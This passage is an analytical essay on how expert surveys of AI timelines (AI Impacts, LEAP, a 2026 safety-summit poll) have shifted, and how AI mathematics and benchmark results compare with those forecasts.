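The newest survey in Roser's chart closed in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, the combined forecast for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, that forecast had moved by only one year.

### The 2023 survey

The team widened its pool from two publication venues to six, adding ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 responses, almost four times as many responses as in 2022. The questions were nearly identical to those in 2022. Usable answers came from 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL).

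| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The year by which respondents expected a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, but it had moved 26 years later in the previous round. The year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has barely changed since 2016.

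The wording of the question doesn't explain the shift. As before, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had later forecasts than those who named years. Their 50% year for HLMI was 2057, 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the others. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, so the forecast moved earlier even if the answers from those who named years are excluded.

A like-for-like comparison in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a better idea of how large the shift was. Among people who named years, the average wait for HLMI, with extreme answers trimmed, was about 12 years shorter than in 2022, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years.

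The new venues don't explain the shift either. Researchers who published in them and those from the two original conferences gave HLMI forecasts that differed by only about three months. Their FAOL forecasts differed by six years, which is still small next to the 48-year shift.

Forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. The team asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The 50% year moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. This is consistent with the larger change for HLMI, because tasks that researchers already expected within a decade had little room to move. But it suggests that researchers had revised their general sense of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular ability. Forecasts have not moved steadily earlier either, since 15 of the 18 tasks that were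 also in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer rounds.

The 2023 paper does not report the statistic Roser used, the median of the individual 50% years, but the raw answers give a range for it. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years away, or 2043. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years, or by 2063, was 50%. The combined median must lie between these dates, so the updated equivalent of Roser's 2061 would be between 2043 and 2063.

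The survey also offers some evidence on Roser's inference from human-level to transformative AI. The median estimate was a 20% chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress worldwide, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Most respondents therefore seem to accept that human-level AI would transform the world, but not that it would do so immediately.

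### One date from two questions

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024. He thought it legitimate to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question. He argued that publishing two separate dates lets readers choose the one they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these reported only the HLMI date, and one reported both.

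He therefore pooled the answers and gave the two questions equal weight, although more people had answered the one about tasks. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's answers, but this made little difference. For each year, he took the median probability instead of the mean, which the survey team had used. The result was a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

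Adamczewski also reported the spread of answers behind the pooled forecast, which was wide. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Answers about FAOL alone were polarised, with many near zero and many others near certainty for 2080 and 2100.

Adamczewski was very confident that showing the spread was an improvement, moderately confident about pooling, and hardly confident about using the median. Pooling is the most debatable of these choices. The pooled date of 2073 is a fair compromise if respondents took the two questions to be about the same event, but if they had different events in mind, it doesn't apply to either one. It is still a useful check on Roser, who relied on the HLMI answers and wrote that most experts saw an even chance within 50 years. In the pooled data only half did, since 2073 is 50 years after the survey.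 The reanalysis also supplies the 80% threshold that Roser had hoped to add to his article.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that the results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out since. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. The best-known figures for what AI researchers expect are therefore more than three years old.

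### Two groups in 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

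The 2050 is easy to mistake for a 50% year like Roser's, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. With F(y) as the chance by year y if agreement comes before 2100, the overall chance is

P(y) = 0.8 × F(y).

This reaches 50% when F(y) is 62.5%, halfway between the experts' figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. A straight line between those points puts the overall 50% year at about 2057.

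This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The straight line probably also makes the figure slightly too late, because the experts' probabilities rise more slowly after 2050 than before.

The 2057 date is for a different event from Roser's 2061, although the two are close. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, so LEAP's target is much easier in these respects. It is harder in that the system has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

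The LEAP date is still surprising because it is ten years later than the 2047 from the 2023 survey, despite two and a half years of rapid progress in between. The need for agreement and the mix of panelists may each explain some of the difference. LEAP's definition also covers the economy occupation by occupation, and in Grace's surveys the question about occupations produced far later dates than the one about tasks. The LEAP result makes it hard to say that experts in general now expect human-level AI by the 2040s.

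LEAP also has a question closer to Roser's concept of transformative AI. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture is a technology of the millennium. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, both groups had raised their expectations, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

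People who work on the risks of AI expect human-level AI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents named the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045.

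This definition includes physical jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, so an easier target probably doesn't explain why the date is more than twenty years earlier. The choice of respondents matters more, because someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to build a career around its dangers and is unlikely to be invited to such a meeting. The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, compared with medians of 5% or 10% for similar questions in the 2023 survey.

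The safety leaders have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers, so selection doesn't prove them wrong. But people who read the same forecasts and discuss them with one another will tend to give similar dates whether or not those dates are right. The close agreement within the group is therefore weak evidence for 2033.

### Forecasts and events

It is too early to score these forecasts of human-level AI, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 also forecast smaller milestones. In one, AI would pick a famous open problem in mathematics from a list and solve it "without more input from humans". The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The 50% year for this milestone was just after the one for HLMI, so 2047 or later. Strictly speaking, this order makes little sense, because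 a machine that can do every task should be able to do this one too.

AI has since helped to solve two of the seven. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, by proving that the equations break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

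A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs checked the proof itself.

The Riemann proof does not meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge contributed a great deal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then guided the search towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

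The Navier–Stokes result is a better candidate, since OpenAI credits its model with the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had heard rumours about where the proof came from and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the model needed no help after receiving the problem, the milestone arrived about twenty years before its 50% year. Even if it needed help, AI is far closer to the milestone than most respondents expected. In October, OpenAI released another 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres.

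Forecasters have also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that both experts and superforecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters from that tournament supplied the inputs that moved Cotra's 50% year later, to about 2080, so their error is a reason to trust that date less.

Something similar may have happened in LEAP's spring 2026 survey. Panelists forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the forecast increase had happened with more than seven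 months of the year left.

The same panelists expected a longer wait for AI that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, with median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is less than three times the length Mythos had reached, and that length had just doubled, so the public's date in particular looks too late.

### What early milestones imply for human-level AI

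A single early milestone proves little, because an event has an even chance of happening before its 50% year. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If their probabilities for the mathematics milestone followed a similar curve, they gave it roughly a 10% chance of arriving by now, and events with a 10% chance happen fairly often.

The forecasting errors on benchmarks, software tasks and mathematics all seem to be in the same direction, so the whole pattern is harder to explain by luck. But the errors are not independent. If AI models in general improve faster than expected, they will beat many forecasts at once, so a dozen misses may reflect only one mistake about the pace of progress. That mistake would still matter for HLMI forecasts, because anyone who expected slow progress on mathematics probably expected slow progress in many other areas.

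But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task to fall:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

where each T is the date at which machines can do one of the n tasks better and more cheaply than people. If mathematics falls twenty years early, HLMI comes sooner only if mathematics would otherwise have been among the last tasks, or if whatever sped it up also speeds up the slowest ones.

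The respondents expected mathematics to be among the last tasks AI would master. They placed only six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey more than ten years away: solving a famous open problem, producing theorems fit for top journals, writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and installing the wiring in a house, the only manual task of the six. Progress in mathematics has therefore removed some of the obstacles they considered most serious, which is a good reason to think their HLMI date was too late.

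It also suggests that they misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks, which could also delay HLMI. They gave better than even odds that within ten years AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, and that a two-legged robot would outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets. If machines take longer to master physical work than these respondents thought, HLMI could arrive long after AI has overtaken people at research. Some of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 expected this, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so slow progress in robotics would delay HLMI but not the AGI that LEAP's panelists were forecasting.
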